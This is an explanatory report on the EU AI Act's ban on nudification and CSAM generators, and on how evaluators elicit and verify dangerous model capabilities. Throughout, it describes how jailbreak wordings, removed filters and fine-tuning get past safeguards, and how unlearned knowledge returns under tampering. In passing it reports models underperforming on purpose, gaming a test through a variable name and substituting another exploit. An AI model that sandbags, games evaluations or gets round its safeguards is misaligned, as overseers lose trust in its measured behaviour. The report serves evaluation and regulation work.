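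Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the articles, defines several of these words. "Realistic" refers to whether the person's face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, so a believable nude of a politician would qualify even if it were set on the moon, but a cartoon would not. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A partly nude picture that reveals none of these falls outside the ban unless it shows sexually explicit activity. Article 5(1b) also excludes from the ban edits that don't change the exposure or sexual activity in an existing picture, such as a new background or better contrast.

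The definition excludes much of what provoked the ban. Seck and Maier note that many of the Grok pictures on X, such as those of women in bikinis, would not necessarily be covered, so AI Forensics' figure of 53% for people in minimal clothing is not an estimate of prohibited images. The fully nude and explicit deepfakes that testers found through Grok's standalone service come much closer to meeting the definition. An inspector who asked only for bikini pictures could collect hundreds of humiliating images without showing that the system generates prohibited material.

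Point (bb) covers CSAM, as defined in an earlier directive on the sexual abuse of children. It has no consent condition and does not require an identifiable child, so it also covers wholly synthetic pictures. The exception for unchanged exposure in Article 5(1b) does not apply to it. Point (bb) allows for national legal defences, which can protect police work and authorised testing.

Article 5(1a) then narrows both prohibitions, with separate conditions for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. The Act prohibits a deployer from using even a lawful system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, but does not prohibit accidental generation. Its general definition of a deployer also excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a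 man who uses AI at home to undress a neighbour in a photograph would normally be dealt with under criminal law instead.

For providers, there are two cases. The Act prohibits the system if generating the forbidden material is its intended purpose. It also prohibits a system with another purpose if the following conditions hold together:

foreseeable outcome + reproducible outcome + no significant technical modification needed + inadequate safeguards

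A system's capabilities matter because they affect whether a harmful outcome is foreseeable. The article refers to the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities", which covers more than the trained model. A button for uploading photographs of people or a mode advertised for sexual content can make the harmful outcome more foreseeable even if the model stays the same. Since January 2026, the provider of a realistic photo editor would also find it hard to argue that it could not have anticipated requests to undress people.

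Reproducibility is less clear, because the article sets no success rate. A tester who obtains one prohibited image and never gets another has shown that the system can produce it, but perhaps not that the outcome is reproducible. The article could be read to require that the same request usually works again, or that ordinary users can get the result repeatedly, even if they need many attempts. Under the second reading, a system that produces the image once in a thousand tries could qualify if each try is quick and free. A success rate like the 45 out of 55 that Reuters reported would satisfy either reading, although the reporters did not ask for full nudity.

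The condition about technical modification reflects much of what AlgorithmWatch wanted. Rewording a request is plainly not a technical modification, while retraining a model on thousands of new pictures probably is a significant one. It is less clear whether switching off a filter in a settings file, or adding a small component that someone else has already trained, would be significant. These steps can take minutes, and the article does not specify whether "significant" refers to the effort involved or to the change in what the system can do.

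Many of the remaining cases then depend on the safeguards. These must "reliably prevent" the outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and must also correct misuse that people observe or report. On a natural reading, a provider needs both, so good filters would not excuse a provider that left a known way around them open for months. A provider that has truly removed the capability is in a different position, since its system no longer produces the outcome that safeguards would have to prevent.

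### How recital 12 qualifies the test

Recital 12 states that the prohibition should not stop providers "from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images and similar material. A company may therefore build a model that could produce abusive pictures, as long as it does not offer a prohibited system based on it. This is the main reason Article 5 cannot be called a ban on capability. The legal duty begins when the provider puts the system on the market or into service.

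According to the recital, preventive measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. Because the effect must be demonstrable, a provider that has installed a filter but never measured how often it fails would struggle to show that the filter is adequate. The state-of-the-art standard also invites comparison with competitors. If several similar services reliably decline a request and one fulfills it, the provider of that one will find it hard to call its safeguards adequate.

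"Sufficiently reduce" is less strict than the article's "reliably prevent", and neither has a numerical threshold. Suppose users make 100,000 attempts a month to produce such pictures. A safeguard that stops 99% of them lets 1,000 pictures through, while one that stops 99.99% lets through ten. Both greatly reduce the likelihood, but victims of the first would probably not call it reliable. Courts can use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, so a provider would be unwise to rely only on the milder wording.

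Recital 12 is also stricter on circumvention than AlgorithmWatch had proposed. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted careful providers to have no liability for jailbreaks. The recital requires safeguards to account for reasonably foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, which would include many well-known ways of rewording a request. If someone finds a new method, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and how it was released.

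### Three systems under the same test

One example is an app that offers to undress people. Such apps estimate the shape of a body beneath the clothes and invent a nude body to match the lighting, pose and skin tone of the photograph (Euronews, 2026). The makers often market them as "AI art" or entertainment. This vague labelling may be an attempt to avoid the first provider case, because under the AI Act a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider specifies, including in its instructions and promotional material. An investigator can compare the label with other evidence, such as the advertisements, the sample pictures and what the main button does.

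If a system's intended purpose is to undress identifiable people without their consent, the investigator need not show that the outcome is reproducible or examine the filters. The provider's best defence would be consent. Under Recital 12, a system may be intended for intimate pictures if it has suitable means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person depicted. A box in which the user ticks "I have permission" would hardly meet this condition, because the person in the photograph has no part in it. Even if the provider persuaded a court that the system's purpose was art, the second case would still apply to an app that undresses strangers on request and has no working safeguard.

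A general image editor that a company hosts on its own servers is harder to judge. Suppose people mostly use it to retouch portraits and change backgrounds. Its purpose is lawful, but it accepts photographs of real people and can render bodies realistically, so prohibited pictures are a foreseeable outcome even without technical modification. Testing is needed to find out whether those pictures are reproducible and whether the safeguards are adequate.

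If the editor refused 500 plain requests for nude edits, but a wording already circulating on forums succeeded in 60 of 200 attempts, the refusals would be poor evidence of compliance, because the provider could have foreseen that wording and users could easily repeat it. If an expert instead needed weeks to obtain one picture and could not do so again, the provider would have a strong defence, though it would still need to respond to the expert's report. Because the provider keeps control of the editor, it can look for repeated attempts, suspend accounts and change a filter for everyone on the same day. Recital 12 mentions tracking and reporting misuse as measures that providers with such control could take.

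The provider of an open-weight image model has fewer options after release because it cannot see what users do with their copies or force them to install an update. Before release, it can still filter the training data, train the model to refuse, and include a filter in the published package, though users can often delete that filter. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover the practices prohibited by Article 5. Under Recital 12, however, the release strategy is relevant to which corrective measures are reasonable.

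Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain AI systems, and the Act treats a model alone as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer that publishes only the weights may therefore argue that it has not placed an AI system on the market. That argument is weaker if the developer also supplies a ready-made interface or an online demonstration. Either way, a company that downloads the weights and sells an undressing app based on them would be the provider of that app.

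Tests of openly shared tools suggest that the modification condition will often be easy to satisfy. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* reports that AI Forensics tested popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and applications. Seven of the nine most popular undressed a woman when given a plain six-word prompt. Only 3% of the tools AI Forensics audited had any moderation. The nine tools are too few to represent the whole platform, but they are the ones most people encounter first. Users don't need to modify the seven tools to get this result, so for those tools nobody has to decide how much retraining counts as significant.

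A better protected open model is a harder case. If its refusals fail only after a third party retrains it extensively, the original provider should benefit from the modification condition, and the third party would be the one to pursue if it offered the altered system to others. If a widely available add-on removes the same refusals in five minutes, the outcome may depend on how a court interprets "significant".

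### Guidelines, penalties and enforcement

The Commission published draft guidelines on the new prohibitions on 2 December, the day the bans began to apply, and opened the draft to comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines are meant to explain how the bans apply and complement its general guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The Commission says those general guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on interpretation. Providers therefore had to meet the "reasonable and adequate" standard from the first day without final guidance on how the Commission interprets it.

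Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two for most companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A group with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, while a small app company with a turnover of €1 million could be fined no more than €70,000. For the small company, losing access to the European market may be a greater threat than the fine. Individuals and organisations can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

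According to TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the primary enforcers are national market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU rules. With certain exceptions, the Regulation makes the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model that the same company or corporate group developed. The Commission also has authority over AI systems embedded in very large online platforms. Grok would probably fall under the AI Office on both X and its own website, because its developer also builds the models. This would close the gap AI Forensics identified between the two under the Digital Services Act.

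Undressing apps built on another company's model are the plainest violations of the EU ban, but they would normally fall to national authorities, and some countries are poorly prepared. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators fifteen months after the deadline, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Belgium's telecommunications regulator will probably take the role, but parliament had yet to approve the necessary law or set a date for a vote, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*.

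On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten undressing websites most popular in the EU were still accessible, according to the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the finding suggests that few of these operators had withdrawn in advance. The Commission has also started to question companies that lead users to such services, using the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they assess and reduce the risk of spreading undressing apps. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights group Witness wants oversight to include payment services too. Pressure on intermediaries could work faster than a fine against an operator whom no authority can find, but it leaves the app available to anyone who knows another way to reach it.

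### How the United Kingdom and the United States differ

Several British statutes each cover part of the problem. The Online Safety Act 2023, as Just Security explains, imposes duties such as risk assessment and takedown on platforms and search providers, but does not prohibit harmful model outputs as such. It mainly covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users can encounter one another's content. A standalone chatbot can fall into one of these groups, for instance if it searches the web or produces pornographic images, but its duties then depend on that function. These limits explain the narrow scope of Ofcom's Grok investigation.

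Other British measures concern people and tools. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences of making an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or asking someone to make one. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted for generating CSAM. In December 2025 the government announced a similar ban on creating and supplying nudification tools. Like the first provider case in the EU, these tool offences depend on the tool's purpose, so they fit a general image editor with poor safeguards much less well.

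The British government also planned to use the same Bill to make platforms remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours, according to Digital Watch's news round-up *Italy orders Amazon to stop processing sensitive employee data after privacy ruling*. That duty would fall on platforms and apply only once an image exists, so it would not address the system that made the image.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Platforms that host user content must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. A person who generates such an image of an adult and keeps it on a phone does not commit the Act's publication offence, and the Act does not require the generator's provider to prevent the image from being made.

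State and local authorities have gone further by targeting the services that make sexual deepfakes. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of undressing websites under consumer protection and other existing laws. California's Assembly Bill 621, which the governor signed in October 2025, strengthened victims' claims against such services and against companies that knowingly keep them running. The actions over Grok by California's attorney general and 35 other attorneys general also put pressure on the provider of a general-purpose system, but they relied on existing powers and did not create a national standard for safeguards.

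The differences become clearer when each law applies to the same company, one that hosts a general image editor for private use and has no public gallery.

| Law | What it attaches to | Consequence for the editor's provider |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | The system, including its safeguards | Must have adequate safeguards if prohibited images are foreseeable and reproducible |
| UK Online Safety Act | The service | Duties only if the editor has a function that the Act covers, such as producing pornography |
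| UK offence of making intimate deepfakes | The user's act and its output | Mainly concerns the user |
| UK offence on CSAM-generating tools | The tool and its purpose | Unlikely to apply to a tool made for ordinary editing |
| US Take It Down Act | The published output and the hosting platform | Little or no duty while the pictures stay private |
| California Assembly Bill 621 | Sexual deepfake services and those that support them | Less suited to a service with another main purpose |

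Of these laws, only the EU's requires a general image editor to have strong enough safeguards before it can be offered. A regulator applying the Take It Down Act can start with a picture and a removal request, but an authority investigating an editor under Article 5 of the EU law has to establish what the editor can repeatedly produce, how much effort that takes, and whether better safeguards were reasonably available.

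## How do evaluators find out what a model could produce?

Developers of large language models have more experience with this question than most people who test image generators, because they check how much each major model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. These checks, called capability evaluations, start by specifying a harm and a person who might cause it, and end by comparing the model's score with a threshold.

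### The steps of a capability evaluation

Evaluators begin by specifying the harm and who would cause it. In June 2026, Anthropic, an AI developer, released one model as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes two chemical and biological threats. One is a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a known weapon. The other is a well-resourced team trying to develop a new weapon without a world-leading specialist. Each threat needs its own tests because a model that explains published methods clearly might help the individual a great deal and the team hardly at all.

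Evaluators next choose tasks that need some of the same skills as building a weapon, since they cannot have someone build one with a model's help to see whether it works. To assess the threat from new weapons, Anthropic used a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an undisclosed experiment. It has to predict the numbers for other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Many routes to a biological weapon involve designing sequences, but all of them also require much else. A low score would be reassuring, while a high score would show only that the model can overcome one of many obstacles.

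Evaluators also limit the time and computing resources used in a test. The people who took Dyno's test were told to spend at most two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. Such limits should reflect the resources the imagined attacker would have, and limits that suit a lone graduate would be far too low for a government laboratory.

The evaluators then have the model attempt the task and score the results. Anthropic ran eight attempts with minimal prompting. Dyno graded these attempts the same way it grades people, by how well the predictions ranked the sequences and how well the best new design worked.

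Anthropic set two thresholds using the scores of 57 people whom Dyno had tested since 2018, all from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The lower threshold was their 75th percentile, and the higher one was the best person's score. Mythos 5's average passed the lower threshold on both measures. One of its eight design attempts also beat the best person's score, so using its best attempt instead of its average would have given a more alarming result.

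Companies can also set different thresholds for the same test. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a set of virology troubleshooting questions on which human experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic considers a score notable once it reaches that average, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of the experts. Mythos 5 scored 56% and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable widely released model at the time, scored 55.78%, both above either threshold. For three newer biology tests, OpenAI drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to choose thresholds, and acknowledges that setting them is difficult.

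### Means of elicitation, from prompts to retraining

The easiest way to get more out of a model is a better prompt. ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and counts how many of 16 markers of progress towards a working attack it reaches. In Anthropic's trials, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 in a single uninterrupted attempt and 10.75 when the test software told it to keep trying each time it stopped early, a gain of 3%. Prompts that draw on specialist knowledge may add much more, but they take experts' time. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, users who had more scientific expertise and put more work into elicitation got more capability from the model.

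Evaluators can also repeat a request many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on a simulated attack against an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, completed the attack in three of ten attempts, so an evaluator who ran the test only once would most likely have seen it fail.

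Each extra attempt takes computing time, and somebody has to score it. Repeated attempts help a real attacker only if the attacker can recognise a success. A program can check whether an attack on a browser works, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right.

Tools and longer run times let a model do more than answer from memory. In another version of the RNA test, Anthropic allowed 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, and supplied eight scored reports of earlier attempts. Mythos 5 improved on every measure except its prediction score across all sequences. Anthropic changed the time, tokens and reports together, so the result doesn't show which helped most. All three raise computing costs, and complicated set-ups break more easily. Anthropic found that faulty tool calls had slightly affected its earlier scores for another model.

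None of these methods helps much if the model refuses, so developers can test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used one for expert red-teaming, trials with human teams, and its automated tests on known biological weapons. It also used one to test the next model, Mythos 5.1, on running influence campaigns.

A helpful-only version is dangerous if it leaks, and outsiders can usually test one only if the developer gives them access. It may also differ from the released model. Anthropic's helpful-only model was an earlier version of Mythos 5. The company did not directly compare it with the released model, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. In a small fraction of tasks, the helpful-only model still considered refusing or not trying very hard, though Anthropic found no sign that this had made the model's results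 materially worse.

A developer that tests the ordinary version has to decide how to score refusals. OpenAI counts them as correct answers, which gives a cautious upper estimate. Astra refused more often than earlier models in some of the biology tests, so the adjustment matters:

| OpenAI's test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
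| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjustment took Astra over the threshold only in the test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire by doing laboratory work. The two scores on this 60-question test correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals that originally scored zero. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out instead of counting them as correct. That method would give a score of 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. However, a model probably refuses the most dangerous questions most often, and neither method shows how well it would have answered them.

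The strongest method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the task. It can bring out knowledge that no prompt reaches, as the tampering tests by Che and colleagues showed. But it needs suitable data, computing power and skill, and in biology the data may itself be hazardous. The results are also harder to interpret, because a model that succeeds after fine-tuning may have learned the task from the new examples. A model that needs only a few dozen examples probably had most of the capability already, while one that needs many thousands may have learned something new.

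OpenAI tested several elicitation methods on Astra, including prompting and scaffolding, which is software that helps a model plan and use tools. OpenAI describes the results as a lower bound, since more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal greater capabilities.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test found and what a later, better effort finds. Evaluators can measure it only in hindsight and relative to the best effort so far. In 2025 experiments by Che and colleagues, the gap between input attacks and tampering was 38 percentage points for the same model.

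A gap can also arise because a model stops working early. In one of its tests, Anthropic asks models to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved an average speedup of 32.64 times, compared with 50.67 times for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The transcripts show that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, and that its strongest attempts came close to Opus 4.7's strongest. Anthropic's explanation is that Opus 4.8 had the capability but used it less consistently. An evaluator who saw only the averages would have concluded that the newer model had lost much of its capability.

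However, scores can also rise without better elicitation, because of a fix to the test itself. Anthropic had run earlier versions of the same test on different types of processor, which affected the measured speedups. After it fixed this in June 2026, Mythos Preview's score rose from 42.42 to 60.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose by 59%.

Tests can overstate capability too. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some interim versions of Astra had worked out from the name of a software variable that each question had exactly one correct answer. A person using the model for real research would not have that clue.

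Developers have to decide on safeguards without knowing the size of the gap, so both companies leave a safety margin. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help significantly with known biological weapons unless there is compelling evidence that it cannot. OpenAI applies its stronger biology safeguards to Astra as a precaution but accepts that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

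### What the EU code of practice asks

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models, those that could pose large-scale risks. Companies that sign the code commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of missing a capability. They must at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and software people are expected to use with it. The methods the code mentions include fine-tuning, tools, better prompts and more computing time during the test.

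The code also requires companies to give evaluators adequate access and time. Access can include the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Companies must also involve qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable.

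Outside evaluators can have difficulty finding the limits of a model's abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's ability to automate AI research. According to Anthropic's extract from METR's report, the tasks were not hard enough to establish one. METR judged, partly from background information, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate projects of several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

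Under the code, evaluators' elicitation should match what a realistic attacker could do, so the standard depends on the attacker. For a weapon that only a large team could build, that means expert prompting, expensive tools and perhaps fine-tuning. For an abusive image, the attacker may be a teenager with a phone, a few spare hours and a forum where people share working prompts. The code's chapter containing this rule will not apply to most specialised image generators, but the rule would suit them well.

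### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, and Anthropic judged their cyber capability by testing Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. A tester with access only to Fable 5 would have learned little about that capability, because Fable 5 adds classifiers, which flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench. In Anthropic's apps, these classifiers pass flagged requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 reached 40% of the available markers on ExploitBench, compared with 78% for Mythos 5.

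In biology, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of replacing the world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest single piece of evidence for the capability came from a harmless exercise in which six teams planned how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with an expert in language models. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had one.

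Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If all six teams were equally good, the generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, so the result is compatible with that view. But six teams are too few to rule out a real advantage for specialists. Expert graders estimated that the work, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The exercise did not test this estimate, because it included no teams working without the model.

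Other evidence, however, suggested limits to what Mythos 5 could do. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes went ahead with plans even after noticing flaws in them. In a separate exercise, five teams used it to plan a biological attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so its conclusion rests largely on proxy tasks and expert opinion.

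In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. It also reaches this level if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

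By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the flaws in that test were public, and Astra might have learned about them in training. According to OpenAI's system card, in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again ran its own code in the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

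In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protected environment and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These results and the two previously unknown flaws are better evidence than the perfect score, because the model could not have memorised attacks that did not yet exist. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples concern browsers and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether Astra's skills would extend to other targets, and it took the more cautious view.

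Astra's 100% and Mythos 5's 78% on ExploitBench are not directly comparable because OpenAI combined five attempts at each flaw and gave full credit if any succeeded completely, while Anthropic used three attempts. The companies' risk categories also differ. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but still decided to add safeguards before releasing the model to the public as Fable 5.

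### What happens when novices use the model

A high score on a task test doesn't show how much a model would help a particular person. Human uplift trials measure this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. These trials are slow and expensive, so many are small. In one of Anthropic's trials on chemical weapons, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use language models as well. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble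 the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with does not cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having no effect.

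The interval is so wide because only nine people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the main result doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with language models than without them. When Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that language models multiply the success rate in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose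 this analysis after the low completion rates became apparent, so it carries less weight than the registered outcome.

The participants' difficulties partly explain why models that scored well on tests helped them so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and novices may not know enough to notice such errors. Two in five participants with language models never uploaded an image to them, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

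The trial measured what novices achieved after four hours of training in how to use language models, whereas Anthropic's exercises paired scientists with people who were already expert at using them, so the results apply to different kinds of attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and they tested models older than Mythos 5 and Astra. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

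### Applying the procedure to image generators

Most of these steps also apply to image generators. An evaluator of a photo editor could specify a user who wants a nude picture of a colleague, allow that user an evening and a free account, and try plain requests as well as wordings that already circulate online. The evaluator could use photographs of adults who have agreed to the test, as the Reuters reporters did when they used pictures of themselves. Human reviewers could then score whether each result is realistic, shows intimate parts and still resembles the person.

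The main difference from biology is that an abusive picture is itself the harm. Someone who gets a correct answer about a virus still needs materials, equipment and skill, and most participants in the biology trial failed at that stage. A picture requires no further steps, and the person in it may be harmed as soon as anyone else sees it, so a trial of whether novices can turn the output into harm would add little. A small trial could still show how quickly ordinary people find a wording that gets the model to produce such a picture.

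Repeated attempts also matter more, because users can recognise a success at a glance. If a generator produces the forbidden picture in 1% of attempts, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting it. An evaluator who tries each request once and averages the results would report a low success rate, even though a patient user would probably succeed.

Thresholds based on human experts' performance make little sense for such pictures, because a mediocre but believable fake can humiliate someone just as badly as one made by a skilled photo retoucher.

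OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which is a sensible precaution when the aim is to estimate what the model itself could do. Evaluators of image generators should also treat refusals differently, because under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, a refusal may be a safeguard working as it should. Counting it as a success for the attacker would make a careful provider look careless. An image company could follow Anthropic in reporting results both without safeguards, to show how much harm the safeguards have to prevent, and with them, to show what users can get.

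Evaluators need to be similarly careful with fine-tuning. If they retrain a hosted generator on thousands of nude pictures and it then produces more of them, they have learned little about what its customers can do. The same experiment is more realistic for an open-weight generator.

Evaluators have less need for harmless substitutes when testing image generators than when testing for weapons, because consenting adults can make a direct test possible. They do need substitutes when testing for CSAM, because no one can consent to its creation and a successful test could itself be a crime.

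## Has a missing capability been removed, or only hidden?

Filters and refusals are meant to keep users from reaching a capability that remains in the model. A developer can also try to remove the capability through unlearning, or prevent the model from acquiring it. If this works, hostile users have nothing to elicit. But evaluators have difficulty confirming that it worked, because a model that lacks a capability and a model that merely fails to show it can give identical answers to every prompt.

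### What a tampering test looks for

Training changes a model's weights only as much as needed to improve its results on the training examples. If those examples reward useless answers about viruses, a small change to how the model turns its knowledge into answers may be enough, and the weights that encode the knowledge can stay much the same. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues that called such a change a "wrapper" around the original capability. Prompts reach the capability only through the wrapper, so they may all fail to elicit it even when it is still there.

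A tampering test bypasses the wrapper by altering the model itself, then repeats the questions. If the model can answer only after training on a lot of new material, it may have relearned the subject, as with any fine-tuning. The clearest sign that the knowledge was still there is that the model recovers it after training on a few texts that do not contain the answers.

### How quickly unlearned knowledge came back

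The eight unlearning methods that Che and colleagues compared all started from the same Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters. The researchers saved eight versions of it during training with each method and added one version that other researchers had published, which gave them 65 models. To compare the methods, they calculated an unlearning score:

score = (loss of hazardous knowledge − loss of general ability) / (original hazardous knowledge − result of guessing)

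A model scores 1 if its accuracy on the hazardous questions falls to the level of guessing and it loses no other ability. Representation rerouting came closest, lowering accuracy on the hazardous biology questions by 44 percentage points and general ability by about one point. The original model's accuracy on the biology questions was 45 points above guessing, so the score was 43/45, or 0.96.

The table shows the best version from each method. The three percentages are the share of hazardous biology questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

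| Method | What the training does | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | Raises the model's error on hazardous text only | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | Does the same while attacking the activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
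| Representation noising | Pushes activations towards random noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | Imitates someone ignorant of the subject | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | Turns activations away from their original direction | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | Rehearses against simulated retraining | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | Removes the parts of the activations that hazardous answers rely on | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

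The five input attacks were two automated searches guided by the model's gradients, a search for likely-sounding text, a method in which another language model proposes the wording, and a prompt that a person wrote. Two of the six tampering attacks disturbed activations, and one deleted the least important weights. The other three retrained the model, one on unrelated text and two, to different extents, on biology papers.

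Only tamper attack resistance kept the model well below its original score under every attack, and it did so by damaging the model so badly that it could barely hold a conversation. This is weak evidence that anyone can remove one subject without harming the model's other abilities. Every method that preserved the model's general usefulness lost more than 30 points of its apparent success to tampering.

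Much of the knowledge came back after a single update, meaning one adjustment of the model's weights. For six of the eight methods, one update on 64 short excerpts from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points. So few excerpts could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions. Che and colleagues say all their retraining took at most 16 updates and 128 examples, but their appendix lists some runs with 50 updates and 400 examples, so a few of the highest scores may have needed the longer runs. Even that is very little training, and the most laborious input attack, which ran the model up to 25,600 times, achieved much less.

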